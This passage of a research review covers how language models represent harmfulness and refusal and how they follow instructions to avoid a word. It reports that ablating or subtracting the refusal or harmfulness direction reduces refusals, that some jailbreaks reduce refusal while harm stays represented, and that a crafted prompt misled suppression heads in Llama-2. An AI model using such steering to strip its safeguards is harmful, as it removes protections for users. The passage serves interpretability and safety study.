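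A reader on a research forum asked whether the "refusal rate" in the plot for this task meant the rate of answering "No". If so, the reader argued, the refusal direction had failed to produce an actual refusal, because "No" answers the question and a model that refuses would decline to answer it. This might undermine the claim that the direction controls refusal.

Zhao confirmed that "refusal rate" meant the share of "No" answers in this task, but the share of answers containing stock refusal phrases in the other steering experiments. Zhao explained that the "refusal direction" is so named mainly because steering along it produces words that express refusal, and that the context determines which words those are. The effect may be shallower than a decision to decline. If the prompt did not prescribe the two answers, Zhao expected that the model would sometimes decline to answer and sometimes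 still say something like "No".

This reply makes the refusal direction sound more like a preference for certain words than Arditi and colleagues' yoga example suggests, because the steered model's output in that example also included a reason for refusing. The two accounts are compatible if a model that has begun to refuse then generates a reason to fit the refusal. The reply inversion task calls for a one-word answer, which leaves no room for a reason.

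Reblitz-Richardson repeated the task on newer models and counted how many answers changed. Steering along the harmfulness direction flipped 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama result failed a stricter test, which compared the harmfulness direction with random directions at matched steering strength. In that test, the harmfulness direction flipped no answers and moved them slightly towards "harmless". Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim only on Qwen. This doesn't refute the earlier results, which came from other Llama models, but it is a reason to run the same control on those models. Steering strength also matters, since an earlier attempt by Reblitz-Richardson found no effect because the steering vector was too short.

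### Does each kind of harm have its own direction?

Zhao and colleagues also report that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. Joad and colleagues similarly found that the refusal directions for hate speech and for help with crimes nearly coincided in Gemma. If Zhao and colleagues are right, a model represents different harms in partly different ways and then uses much the same mechanism to refuse them.

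A team writing on a research forum traced harmfulness directions through the training of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, using 39 checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) that its developers had released. The team used seven categories of harmful prompts: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. For each category at each checkpoint, they computed a direction as the difference between the model's mean activations on 1,000 harmful prompts and on 1,000 harmless ones. They also computed a general direction from all the categories.

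The categories kept separate directions throughout training. Violence and non-violent crime stayed close to the general direction, discrimination was further away, and privacy was the furthest. These distances settled within the first few thousand training steps. The largest single change came much later, when the developers first fine-tuned the model on conversations. All the directions then shifted together, and those for privacy and hate speech moved somewhat closer to the general direction.

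Part of this structure reflects vocabulary rather than harm. The team scored each direction by the chance that a random harmful prompt projects further along it than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores were around 0.9 or higher even at the start of training, when the network had random weights and had learned nothing about harm. The directions were separating prompts by words that occurred mostly in the harmful ones. When the team rewrote the test prompts in different vocabulary, early scores for some categories fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, but those for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum. On another test set, whose harmless prompts were edited copies of the harmful ones, the untrained network scored close to chance.

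The harmless prompts were also general instructions on topics unrelated to the harmful ones. A direction for privacy violations could therefore partly represent the topic of privacy, and the distances between categories could partly reflect differences in topic.

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, reduced this problem by pairing prompts on the same topic and with the same sentence form. In one pair, a user wants to set up a hidden indoor operation to grow either illegal cannabis or heirloom tomatoes. They built 100 pairs for each of 11 categories and computed a harmfulness direction for each category in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They then removed whatever each category vector v shared with a general harmfulness direction g:

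category residual = v − (v · g)g

This is the same operation as ablation, applied to a vector instead of an activation. If the general direction contained everything the model represents about harm, the residual would represent only the topic, and steering along it would not make a harmless request seem harmful.

In a version of the reply inversion task, steering along the residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence increased "Certainly" the most in all three models. Residuals for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects, and those for the other five categories, including malware and fraud, had little or none. The ranking of the categories was nearly the same in every model, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.97. Park and colleagues did not compare these effects with those of random directions, but they steered along all the residuals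 at the same strength within each model, so the ones that had no effect are a partial control.

The same experiment gives some of the clearest evidence that a model's harmfulness verdict can change without a matching change in refusal. In Qwen, the residual for hate and harassment raised the rate of "Certainly" by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of ordinary harmless requests. The residual for illegal activity raised "Certainly" by 5.1 points and made the model refuse 7.1%. With about 100 prompts, the illegal activity result rests on only a handful of answers, but the hate and harassment result is far too large to be noise. Both are exceptions, since within each model, categories that raised the harmful verdict more also tended to cause more refusals, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.94.

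A residual is perpendicular to general harmfulness only at the layer where the experimenter adds it. Park and colleagues steered at one layer at a time and measured the activations in later layers. Most residuals moved these activations closer to the general harmfulness direction than random perpendicular directions did. Wollschläger and colleagues saw something similar with refusal directions. Some of the category-specific effect may therefore be mediated by the general direction.

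The Olmo team also steered the chat model with its directions. Adding the harmfulness direction to the model's activations raised the refusal rate sharply, in some cases to nearly 100%. Subtracting it lowered the rate only modestly from a baseline of 31% on a mix of harmful and harmless prompts. If refusal depended only on how harmful a request seemed, subtracting the direction should have removed most refusals, as ablating the refusal direction does in many models. Refusal may also depend on other things, or subtracting one average direction may leave enough evidence of harm in the activations to cause refusal.

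### What does the refusal depend on?

A model that represents harmfulness separately from refusal could still use much more than harmfulness to decide whether to refuse. For example, it might use whatever lets it judge that returning extra change to a cashier is good. Reblitz-Richardson tested this possibility with activation patching, mainly in OLMo-3-7B.

The test needs a representation of moral content. Reblitz-Richardson compared activations on morally loaded and neutral texts, such as a driver stopping to help a fallen cyclist and a driver slowing down near one. Such comparisons give several directions, which together with all their combinations form a moral subspace. The harmfulness direction lies partly inside this subspace and partly outside it.

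The patching used pairs of closely matched requests, one harmful and one harmless. In one illustrative pair, the user wants help either embezzling from an employer or handling the employer's money honestly. Copying activations from one request's run into the other changes two measurements: the projection on the refusal direction, and the projection on a direction for approving or disapproving moral judgements. Reblitz-Richardson then repeated the patch but copied only the part of the activation that lies in the moral subspace, and calculated

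transfer = (change caused by the restricted patch) / (change caused by the full patch)

A transfer of 1 would mean the moral subspace carries everything responsible for the change, and 0 would mean it carries nothing. In OLMo, as the subspace grew from 1 to 3, 8 and 16 directions, the transfer for moral judgement rose from 0.05 to 0.46, 0.59 and 0.66. The transfer for refusal rose from 0.03 to 0.27 and then levelled off at 0.22 to 0.24. Copying only the harmfulness direction gave a refusal transfer of 0.33, at least as much as copying the whole moral subspace. Random directions transferred almost nothing.

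Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo depends on harm and on little other moral content. The shape of the curves supports this, but the experiment had only 42 pairs of requests. In one summary comparison, the interval for the difference between moral judgement and refusal ran from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that about 140 pairs would be needed to resolve the difference. The harmfulness direction also accounts for only about a third of the change in refusal (a transfer of 0.33), and the experiment does not identify what accounts for the rest.

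Other models gave different results. The table shows transfers from the same kind of patching, with the moral subspace at its full size.

| Model | Refusal, harmfulness direction only | Refusal, moral subspace | Moral judgement, moral subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

In Llama, moral content affected refusal as much as it affected moral judgement. Qwen's result fell between those of the other two models tested with patching, but there were too few pairs to tell which it resembles. GPT-OSS had no patching test, so the evidence for it is only correlational. Its refusal direction within the written reasoning was closer to the harmfulness direction (cosine 0.49) than to the rest of the moral subspace (0.13).

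Ablation pointed to the same difference between models. Removing the refusal direction from Llama lowered its accuracy on moral questions from 75% to about 60%, while removing random directions had almost no effect. In OLMo, an ablation that ended refusals on one test changed moral accuracy by no more than two percentage points. A second ablation in OLMo, at a single layer, unexpectedly raised refusals from 62% to 78%. The model refused 33 requests it had previously answered and answered 17 it had previously refused. Moral accuracy again stayed the same. The direction clearly influences refusal in OLMo, but removing it at one layer does not stop the model from refusing.

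OLMo's developers released its checkpoints, so Reblitz-Richardson could also examine when refusal appears. In the base model, activations already differ between harmful and harmless prompts, but the direction separating them has a cosine of only 0.155 with the chat model's refusal direction. Random directions with a similar spread would rarely exceed 0.070. The moral directions changed much less during the same stage of training, keeping a cosine of 0.757. Chat training may well connect refusal to an existing representation, as Arditi and colleagues inferred, but in OLMo it also creates a direction that was mostly absent before.

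### A narrow place to measure

Many refusal experiments measure activations at the last template token, just before the answer begins. Reblitz-Richardson warns that activations there vary in very few dimensions, which makes some common comparisons misleading.

The warning relies on a quantity called the participation ratio. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances of the activations along their principal axes, the perpendicular axes that best describe how the activations spread out. Then

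participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The ratio measures roughly how many dimensions the activations vary along. If they varied equally along 15 axes and not at all along the others, it would be 15² / 15 = 15. At the token before the answer, the ratio was 14.7 in OLMo, 12.8 in GPT-OSS, 10.2 in Llama and 8.6 in Qwen. At tokens within the text, it was above 33 in OLMo, Llama and Qwen.

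A researcher could test whether refusal is related to morality by measuring how much of the refusal direction's length lies in a three-dimensional moral subspace. For a random direction in n dimensions, the expected share is about √(3/n). With all 4,096 dimensions of OLMo in use, this is √(3/4096), or 0.03, and a measured share of 0.4 would be striking. With only 14.7 dimensions in use, the expected share rises to √(3/14.7), or 0.45, so 0.4 would be no evidence of a relationship.

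Reblitz-Richardson checked this by testing moral directions that had been left out of the subspace and should have passed. In OLMo, their shares at this token were 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile of 0.557 for random directions with the same pattern of variance. Since even moral directions failed the test there, a low share for refusal would not show that refusal is unrelated to morality. Reblitz-Richardson thinks the architecture makes the small overlap between refusal and moral content likely anyway, so the argument depends on patching.

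Researchers can still compare two directions that both come from this token, provided they use the right level of chance. The cosine between the refusal and moral judgement directions was 0.10 in OLMo, 0.08 in Llama and 0.32 in Qwen. The 95th percentiles for random pairs were 0.41, 0.51 and 0.42, so the values show no detectable relation between the directions. They don't support Reblitz-Richardson's reading of the OLMo and Llama values as active separation of the two decisions, because most random pairs would also fall below the 95th percentile.

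The same caution applies to the cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 that Joad and colleagues typically found between refusal categories in Gemma, because they also measured at the token before the answer. Reblitz-Richardson did not test Gemma, but if its activations at that token are as narrowly spread as those of the other models, many of these cosines would be only slightly higher than random directions can produce. The cosine of 0.92 between hate speech and help with crimes would still be well above that level. Evidence that the other pairs share a component would have to come from steering and ablation.

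## How does a model carry out an instruction not to say a word?

In Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, researchers have found parts of the network that lower a banned word's score just before the model answers. These parts often don't lower it enough, and in Llama-2 they can also suppress words that aren't banned.

### Forbidden facts in Llama-2

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, gave Llama-2 chat models the start of a factual sentence, such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". The models had to complete it truthfully in one word without saying a forbidden word. The forbidden word was either the right answer (California), a wrong answer of the same kind (such as Florida) or an unrelated word (such as floor). Every prompt banned a word, so differences in how the models handled the prompts come from banning the right answer in particular.

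In the 7B model, banning the right answer cut its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, compared with banning a wrong one. If the model had given California a probability of 96%, or odds of 24 to 1, dividing those odds by 1,000 would leave a probability of about 2%. But the researchers kept only facts that the model knew and for which the ban cut the odds at least a hundredfold, so the results describe successful bans and reveal little about how often bans fail.

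The attention part of each layer consists of separate heads, each of which reads from earlier tokens in its own way and adds its own output to the residual stream. The final activation in the 7B model is therefore the sum of 1,057 components: the initial embedding of the token, the outputs of 1,024 heads and the outputs of 32 feed-forward steps. To measure what one component contributes, the researchers took two prompts about the same fact. Prompt B bans the right answer and prompt W bans a wrong one. They then swapped a single output:

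importance of component i = L(component i from B, all others from W) − L(all components from W)

Here L is the log-odds of the right answer, log(p / (1 − p)). A strongly negative importance means the component lowers L when the right answer is banned. The measure leaves out any effect a component has by changing what later components do.

The researchers then swapped in more and more components, starting with the most suppressive. With 35, the suppression was as strong as with all 1,057. The larger models needed about the same number, 36 in the 13B version and 34 in the 70B. Some of the other components raised the banned word's score, which may partly explain why so few were enough to match the total.

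Of the 35 components, 28 are attention heads. The ten most important heads placed on average 19.6% of their attention on the banned word, compared with 0.9% for the other heads. These ten also tended to lower the score of whatever word they attended to. This suggests a simple mechanism in which a head locates the banned word in the prompt and lowers that word's score in the output.

But many heads don't fit that description. The most important one placed 57% of its attention on the forbidden word, while another of the 28 placed only 0.04% there. A head outside the group attended to the word more than this second head did, and was more suppressive. The suppressing heads also attended more to the forbidden word when it was the right answer, so the ban alone cannot determine where at least some of them attend. Wang and colleagues could not fully explain the attention of even one suppressing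 head.

When a ban worked, the model usually gave the most probable answer that wasn't a variant of the banned word. For example, if "Football" was banned and the top four candidates without the ban were "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT" and "Tennis", the model would answer "Tennis". In this task, a ban mostly removes one answer and its variants without changing the order of the others.

### Suppressing a word that nobody banned

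One of the suppressing heads, in layer 27, attends strongly to the word "California" even when a different word is banned. The researchers used this to cause an error. With the irrelevant word "floor" banned, the 7B model correctly placed the Golden Gate Bridge in California with a probability of 96.3%. When the instructions also described the assistant as being "from California", the probability fell to 17.7% and the model's top answer became San Francisco.

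Activation patching confirmed that the suppressing components caused most of this error. Restoring the top suppressing head's output from the original run brought California back to 37.3%, and restoring the top three heads brought it to 59.9%. Restoring four feed-forward steps as well brought it to 94.3%. The error is surprising because language models tend to repeat words from their prompts, so an extra mention of California might be expected to help.

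The same change also made the 13B model answer "Sure thing!" instead of California. The researchers did not find a case that worked on the 70B model, but they may have missed one because they had studied individual heads in detail only in the 7B model.

The researchers argued on a research forum that even simple word suppression might be computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can predict it without running the model. One commenter thought the California example was evidence against this, because the researchers had found it by studying the heads, and their analysis had correctly predicted the error. The researchers replied that this depends on what counts as understanding. Their analysis did predict some behaviour, but the trick worked only some of the time, and they doubted that even a hundred pages could state the rule for when it works. Another commenter noted that models have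 probably seen few requests like this in training, so the mechanism may exist mainly for some other task.

The commenter's argument seems right about the part of the mechanism the researchers studied, since both the prediction and the patching succeeded. We don't yet know whether the rest of the mechanism has a short explanation, and one finicky example is weak evidence that it doesn't.

The suppressing heads in Llama-2 7B evidently don't depend on a clean, general mark for forbidden things, because in this example they suppressed a word that only described the assistant. The network could still have a less reliable mark. The top head attended fully to the banned word only after earlier layers had processed it, and those layers may have added information about the ban.

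### How often does a ban fail?

Rana measured failures as well as successes, using 2,500 prompts with one natural answer each. The prompts included idioms ("spill the ___"), facts, common-sense questions and surreal sentences. An AI judge that had not seen the intended answers checked that each prompt had a clear answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered every prompt in one word, with and without an instruction not to use the natural answer.

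The main variable is P0, the probability that the model says the word when there is no ban. P0 is the total probability of the word's different spellings, such as "Paris" and "PARIS", but doesn't include longer words such as "Parisian". Rana sampled 16 answers to each prompt under the ban, 40,000 in all, and counted how many contained the banned word.

| P0 | Prompts | Answers containing the banned word | 95% interval |
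|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% | 4.4–6.6% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% | 9.8–18.3% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% | 16.5–26.6% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% | 18.3–25.9% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9% | 41.3–46.7% |

A curve fitted to all the answers summarises the trend:

violation probability = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P0), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For a word with P0 = 0.1, the expression in brackets is −2.95 + 0.276 = −2.674, and σ(−2.674) = 1 / (1 + 14.5), or about 6%. For a word with P0 = 0.9, it is −2.95 + 2.484 = −0.466, and σ(−0.466) = 1 / (1 + 1.59), or about 39%. The ban lowers the likely word from 90% to about 39% and the unlikely one from 10% to about 6%, so the likely word loses more probability but is still far more likely to appear.

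The formula is more useful for estimating the failure rate over many prompts than for predicting the result of one. It fits the averages of the five groups well (R² = 0.93), but prompts with the same P0 had very different failure rates. On a comparable measure of fit for individual answers, it scored only 0.165.

The rates also depend on the model and the task. When Candussio and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b play Taboo, its descriptions followed the rules 97.4% of the time if it reasoned in writing first, and 72.2% of the time if it didn't. When it reasoned first, its only violations were related forms of forbidden words. Written reasoning may help because the model can draft a description and check it before answering. The one-word answers in the Qwen experiment didn't allow this.

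### The last layers of Qwen2.5

Rana compared failures with successes inside the network, counting a prompt as a failure if the model's top answer under the ban contained the banned word. There were 624 failures and 1,876 successes. Failures are more common at high P0, so the comparisons use prompts with similar P0 values.

Among prompts with P0 of at least 0.8, the ban lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in successes but only 0.19 in failures. Part of this gap follows from the definition of a failure, which requires the word to stay probable. Among prompts with P0 below 0.2, the ban lowered the probability by 0.02 in the 942 successes and raised it by 0.41 in the 62 failures. These changes nearly cancel across all 1,004 prompts, so on average the ban made little difference to words the model was already unlikely to say.

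The model attended more to the banned word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this pattern does not explain the failures. Before Rana checked the successes, the first version of the paper had attributed many failures to it, on the theory that naming the banned word drew the model's attention away from "Do not". That version also had errors in its calculation of P0, its logit lens and its patching, and Rana reran all the experiments for the corrected version.

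Naming the banned word sometimes backfires. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of failures, compared with 13% of successes. In another 40% of failures, the ban lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but the model still said the word. In the remaining third, the ban had little effect. Rana suggests banning a category, such as cities, instead of naming the word, but did not test this.

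In the logit lens, the banned word had almost no probability before layer 22 (layers are numbered 0 to 27). For prompts with high P0, its probability then changed almost identically in failures and successes when there was no ban. Under the ban, it peaked around layer 25 in successes and fell to 0.22 by the end, while in failures it kept rising to 0.86. These probabilities are for the word's first token only, which other words can share, so they overstate the chance of the whole word.

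Rana also split the word's final score into the amounts that each attention and feed-forward step added. Adding 1 to a word's score multiplies its odds by about 2.7. The table shows the amounts that layer 27 added under the ban, for prompts with P0 of at least 0.8.

| Outcome | Feed-forward step | Attention step |
|---|---|---|
| Banned word avoided | +9.7 | −1.2 |
| Banned word said | +12.4 | −0.8 |

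Without the ban, the two groups had nearly identical contributions. Under the ban, the feed-forward step accounts for most of the difference between them. Attention still matters, because the feed-forward step can respond to the ban only if attention has already brought in information about it.

In the patching experiment, Rana ran the prompts from 125 failures and 125 successes with the ban. At the last token before the answer, Rana replaced the residual stream after one layer with its value from the run without the ban. Patching any layer up to 17 changed the word's probability by less than 0.01, because later layers could still read the ban from earlier tokens. In successes, patching raised the probability by at most 0.07 up to layer 25, then by 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27. In failures, it lowered the probability by up to 0.15. Replacing only a single layer's attention output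 changed the probability by at most 0.10.

Patching layer 27 was bound to reproduce the answer without the ban, because only the conversion to probabilities follows that layer. The small effect at layer 25 is more informative. That patch removes everything the earlier layers have done at this token in response to the ban, yet the word stays almost as suppressed as before. The last two layers can therefore produce most of the suppression on their own, using information about the ban from earlier tokens.

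Rana drew the same number of prompts from each range of P0, so the result for failures gives extra weight to the rare ones at low P0, where the ban raises the word's probability. In the full set, 438 of the 624 failures had a P0 of at least 0.8, and for those the ban lowered the word's probability on average.

### Does a banned word rebound?

People who are told not to think of a white bear often find themselves thinking of one, an effect that psychologists call ironic rebound. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, looked for a similar effect in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. Their prompts introduced a topic, such as farm animals, and told the model not to mention a particular word, such as sheep. Up to 1,024 tokens of other text followed. This filler was either related to the topic, grammatical but nearly empty of content, or repetitive.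 The researchers then measured the probability of the banned word as the next token:

rebound = log₂ P(word after this filler) − average log₂ P(word after the longest fillers)

A rebound of 1 means the word is twice as probable as after the longest fillers. Mann and colleagues report a rebound immediately after the instruction in every model except GPT-OSS-20B, which showed very little and sometimes the reverse. They conclude that related text causes the strongest rebound and repetition the weakest. In their detailed results, though, related text gave the largest total rebound in only five of the nine models, and in three of those five its rebound was barely larger than that of the nearly empty filler.

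They also say the rebound grows with longer filler, but their figures show it shrinking. In 26 of the 27 combinations of model and filler, it fell to half its peak within the shortest quarter of filler lengths.

This pattern has a simpler explanation than ironic rebound. A word that has just appeared in a text is often more likely to appear again than it would be hundreds of words later, whether or not the text bans it. The experiment's baseline of neutral prompts without the instruction cannot separate the two explanations, because removing the instruction also removes its mention of the word. A better control would mention sheep at the same point without banning the word.

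The scale is another reason for caution. A rise in a word's probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 is a rebound of 6.6, but the model will still almost never say the word. Mann and colleagues acknowledge that they measured probabilities, not the text that models write. A reader of the forum post on Llama-2 similarly suggested that the components that raise a banned word's score might only adjust very low probabilities, without making the word a likely answer.

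Mann and colleagues switched off each attention head in Llama-3-8B-Instruct in turn to find the ones involved. Typically, 15 to 20 of the more than 1,000 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. Heads in the first eight layers mostly suppressed the banned word. The strongest suppressors were in layers 8 to 13, and the strongest amplifiers were in layers 12 to 17. A few heads changed the word's score by as much as 4.

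These layers are in the middle of the network, whereas suppression in Qwen2.5 appeared at the end. The different models and tasks could explain this, but so could the different methods. Switching off a head changes everything that later layers compute from its output, so the experiment can find heads that pass on information about the ban as well as heads that directly change the word's score.

### Suppressing an idea or building its opposite

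A ban contains a negation, and a model could handle negation in two ways. To complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___", the model could bring up animals in general and suppress the amphibians, or it could build a representation of "not an amphibian" that directly favours answers such as "dog". Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, call these suppression and construction. They tested for both using 648 pairs of prompts on six base models, most with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

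The models often gave the wrong answer when a sentence contained "not". The researchers compared the scores of two answers, one correct for the sentence with "not" and one correct without it. The correct answer scored higher in at least 92% of cases on ordinary sentences, but in only 45 to 58% on negated ones. Yet adding "not" moved the scores in the right direction in at least 95% of pairs. The models were therefore responding to the negation, but often too weakly for the correct answer to score higher.

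Part of the problem was that some attention heads in the later layers promoted words associated with the negated idea, such as "frog" after "amphibian". When Zhou and colleagues allowed the last token to attend only to itself and the first token in these layers, accuracy on negated sentences rose to between 64 and 69%. They chose the best starting layer for each model using the same prompts, so the true gain may be somewhat smaller.

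They then traced how Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B compute the answer when they get it right. Early attention layers carry information about "not" to the negated phrase, and middle layers carry a combined result to the end of the sentence. In Llama, attention around layer 14 mattered most for getting the answer right. To interpret the attention outputs of nine middle layers, the researchers applied the logit lens and had another language model judge the ten words that each output promoted most and the ten it suppressed most.

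In more than 80% of the examples, at least one layer promoted words related to the negated phrase as a whole, such as "solid" for "not gas" or "America" for "not in Asia". In more than 30%, at least one layer suppressed words related to the idea itself, such as "Europeans" when the sentence ruled out Europe. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models use both methods but rely more on the first, construction. The gap may exaggerate the difference, because far more words count as related to "not gas" than to "gas", so chance matches with the negated phrase are more likely.

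*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim et al., 2026) covers questions closer to a word ban, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" It includes only questions that a model answered correctly without the "not". When the "not" was added, eight models repeated the same answer in 37 to 71% of cases, averaged over the benchmarks. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5, so the problem is not confined to small or old models. These questions are strange, and a model may sometimes treat the "not" as a mistake. Still, models repeated their answer more often when they had been more confident of it, which matches the effect of P0 in Qwen2.5.

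In Gemma 3 12B, Yoon and colleagues found three changes when the model answered a negated question successfully. Some attention heads attended less to the words that identify the original answer, such as "Spain". Others attended more to words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of". Feed-forward steps then promoted a default answer of that kind, such as Paris. This default stayed much the same whichever answer the question excluded. The model was especially likely to give the excluded answer when it was also the default.

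The same changes occurred in failures but were weaker. In one important head, attention to the identifying words fell from 36% to 9% in successes, but only from 38% to 17% in failures. Doubling the change in the feed-forward steps made the model give a different answer in about 41% of its failures, which suggests the mechanism was often working but too weak.

The two studies are compatible because their questions give a model different information to work with. "Not a gas" suggests solids and liquids, so the model can construct something useful from it, whereas "not Madrid" and "do not say Paris" don't suggest any particular alternative. Word bans therefore probably depend more on suppression, combined with whatever alternative the model already favours. This is an inference, since neither study tested instructions to avoid a word.

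Yoon and colleagues also found that adding "not" to a question changed the middle-layer activations at the last prompt token in a similar direction, whatever the answer was. The changes had an average cosine of 0.85 to their mean. Subtracting the mean change brought back the original answer in up to 49% of cases. The direction seems to represent that a question is negated. It doesn't identify the answer to avoid, and it isn't evidence for a general "forbidden" direction, because these questions don't prohibit anything.

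### How bans differ from refusals

A signal can be present in a model without controlling its output, both in word bans and in refusals. Qwen2.5 produced the banned word in many cases where the ban had lowered the word's probability. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks reduced refusal even though the model still represented the request as harmful.

Unlike a refusal, which can be a stock phrase, the output under a word ban is usually still an answer, and it stays close to the original subject. For example, Llama-2 gave its next-best fact. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* reports that models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care instead, and that the banned concept could often still be detected in their activations.

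One fixed direction can make a model refuse almost anything, because the refusal need not depend on the request. But a ban on Paris and a ban on California have to lower the scores of different words. A shared signal could switch on suppression in both cases, but something else would have to select the word. Llama-2 seems to rely heavily on attention to the word in the prompt for this selection, which is why a stray mention of California could misdirect it.

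Bans also fail without any attack. The Qwen2.5 prompts contained no persona, disguise or adversarial suffix, but the model still said the most likely banned words in 44% of its answers. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Rana measured or ablated the refusal direction during a ban, so their experiments don't show whether that direction helps suppress the banned word.

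## Does a banned concept stay readable in the activations?

If a prompt names the concept it bans, as "do not say Paris" does, finding that concept in the activations with a probe proves little. It is more informative to compare a prompt that bans a concept with one that mentions it without a ban. In the experiments that allow this comparison, the ban seldom makes the concept more readable and often makes it less readable.

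### Probing for a banned concept

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, by Ramnauth and Scassellati, studied prompts that ban a concept, mainly with Llama-3.1-8B. Its library covers 17 concepts, including weapons, self-harm, fraud, religion and white bears. It has 408 sentences that express one of the concepts, 408 that keep the setting but leave out the concept, and 170 harder examples that come close to the concept. For white bears, the harder examples include a bear crossing a frozen landscape, a seal resting by a frozen shore and a large animal moving through snow.

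For each concept and layer, the researchers trained a linear probe to tell the sentences that express the concept from the others. The probe gives a score between 0 and 1. They then applied the probes to 680 prompts, which combined 136 requests with five conditions. One request was to describe an arctic environment. It appeared on its own, with an instruction to include a white bear, with a ban on mentioning white bears, with a ban on mentioning "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", and with a ban on mentioning flowers. The main measure is

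gain = (probe score when the prompt bans the concept) − (probe score when the concept is absent)

The table shows the average scores at the layer where the gain was largest, for three choices of which tokens to measure.

| Tokens measured | Layer | Concept absent | Told to include it | Banned by name | Banned by description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 3 | 0.389 | 0.366 | 0.667 | 0.604 |
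| Average over all tokens | 1 | 0.160 | 0.761 | 0.792 | 0.664 |
| Tokens associated with the concept | 4 | 0.073 | 0.873 | 0.883 | 0.556 |

At the last token, the gain in readability from banning a concept by name was 0.278 (95% interval 0.209 to 0.337), and it faded in deeper layers. Averaged over all tokens, the gain was 0.632 and stayed high in almost all layers. Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that a ban suppresses the expression of a concept more than its internal representation. They also tested whether banning a concept makes it more readable than mentioning it does, but did not find this consistently.

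### How much of the gain is simple mention?

An average over all tokens includes the tokens for "white bear". A probe for white bears should respond to those words whether or not the prompt bans them.

The probe scores on the concept's own tokens show how much the word contributes by itself. At layer 0, each token is represented only by its embedding, a list of numbers the model looks up before any layer has run, so the ban can't affect it. The average score there was already 0.802 when the prompt banned the concept by name, compared with 0.219 when the concept was absent. This gain of 0.583 is close to the gain of 0.588 at the final layer. The instruction to include the concept also scored 0.802 at layer 0, and it scored 0.02 to 0.07 higher than the ban from layer 8 onwards. Mentioning the concept can therefore account for the whole gain on these tokens.

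Measuring at the last token is a better test because it leaves out the tokens that name the concept. Oddly, at layer 3, the instruction to include a white bear scored slightly lower than no mention, while the ban scored much higher. This is probably due to word order, since the ban ends with "white bear" and the other instruction continues with "in the description". If the early layers mostly bring in information from nearby tokens, the last token of the ban will receive more information about the name. An instruction such as "Do mention white bear" would have put the name at the end too.

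In deeper layers, the gap between the last-token scores for the two instructions reversed. The score fell under the ban but stayed high under the instruction to include the concept, even though that prompt names the concept further from the end. The instruction itself does seem to matter by then, and the ban leaves less of the concept in the activations just before the model answers.

The effect doesn't depend on the name alone, since banning a concept by description still produced a gain of up to 0.529, at layer 32. But a description also brings the concept to mind for any reader, and the experiment has no prompts that give the description without a ban, so the gain may come from the description rather than the ban. In another model, Mistral-7B, the largest gain from a described ban was 0.526, at layer 0, where it can reflect only the vocabulary of the prompt. In a third, Gemma-7B, it was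 0.481, at the last layer, so the model's own processing may have contributed more there.

Probe scores for the ban on flowers could have shown whether the words "Do not mention" alone raise the score for white bears, but Ramnauth and Scassellati don't report any. They did use that ban in their experiments on attention and on the text the model writes.

### Attention and leakage into the text

In the attention experiment, the researchers measured the model's attention to tokens that name the target concept. The average was 0.0104 when the prompt banned that concept and 0.0095 when it banned a different one (p = .55). This gives no sign of a general shift of attention towards a banned concept, but it is weak evidence against one because the comparison used only seven pairs of prompts. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.0016 to 0.0036, so an increase of more than a third would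 fit the data. There were presumably so few pairs because a prompt that bans a different concept, such as flowers, seldom names the target concept, such as white bears, and so has no tokens to measure.

Some individual heads differed more. A head in layer 14 placed an extra 0.053 of its attention on the concept when the prompt banned that concept instead of another (p = .006). Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so about six would reach this p-value by chance. But three of the five heads with the strongest effects are also among the ten whose attention to the concept increased most when the prompt banned it instead of asking for it. This overlap is some evidence that the effects are not just chance, although both comparisons use the same kind of ban prompts.

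Ramnauth and Scassellati also tested whether the concept leaks into the text by scoring how similar each output was in meaning to the target concept. Text written under a ban on the concept was 0.012 more similar to it than text written with no ban, which they interpret as leakage. The unrelated ban undermines this interpretation, because banning flowers raised the text's average similarity to white bears about twice as much as banning white bears did, from 0.275 with no ban to 0.299. Adding any prohibition may simply change how the model writes.

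They excluded outputs that broke a ban from these analyses, so their report that the bans completely eliminated explicit mentions may overstate the effect. Of 408 outputs under the ban by name, 375 remain. If all 33 missing outputs mentioned the concept, the violation rate was 8%, not far below the 10% of outputs that mentioned the concept without a ban.

### Writing one thing while not thinking about another

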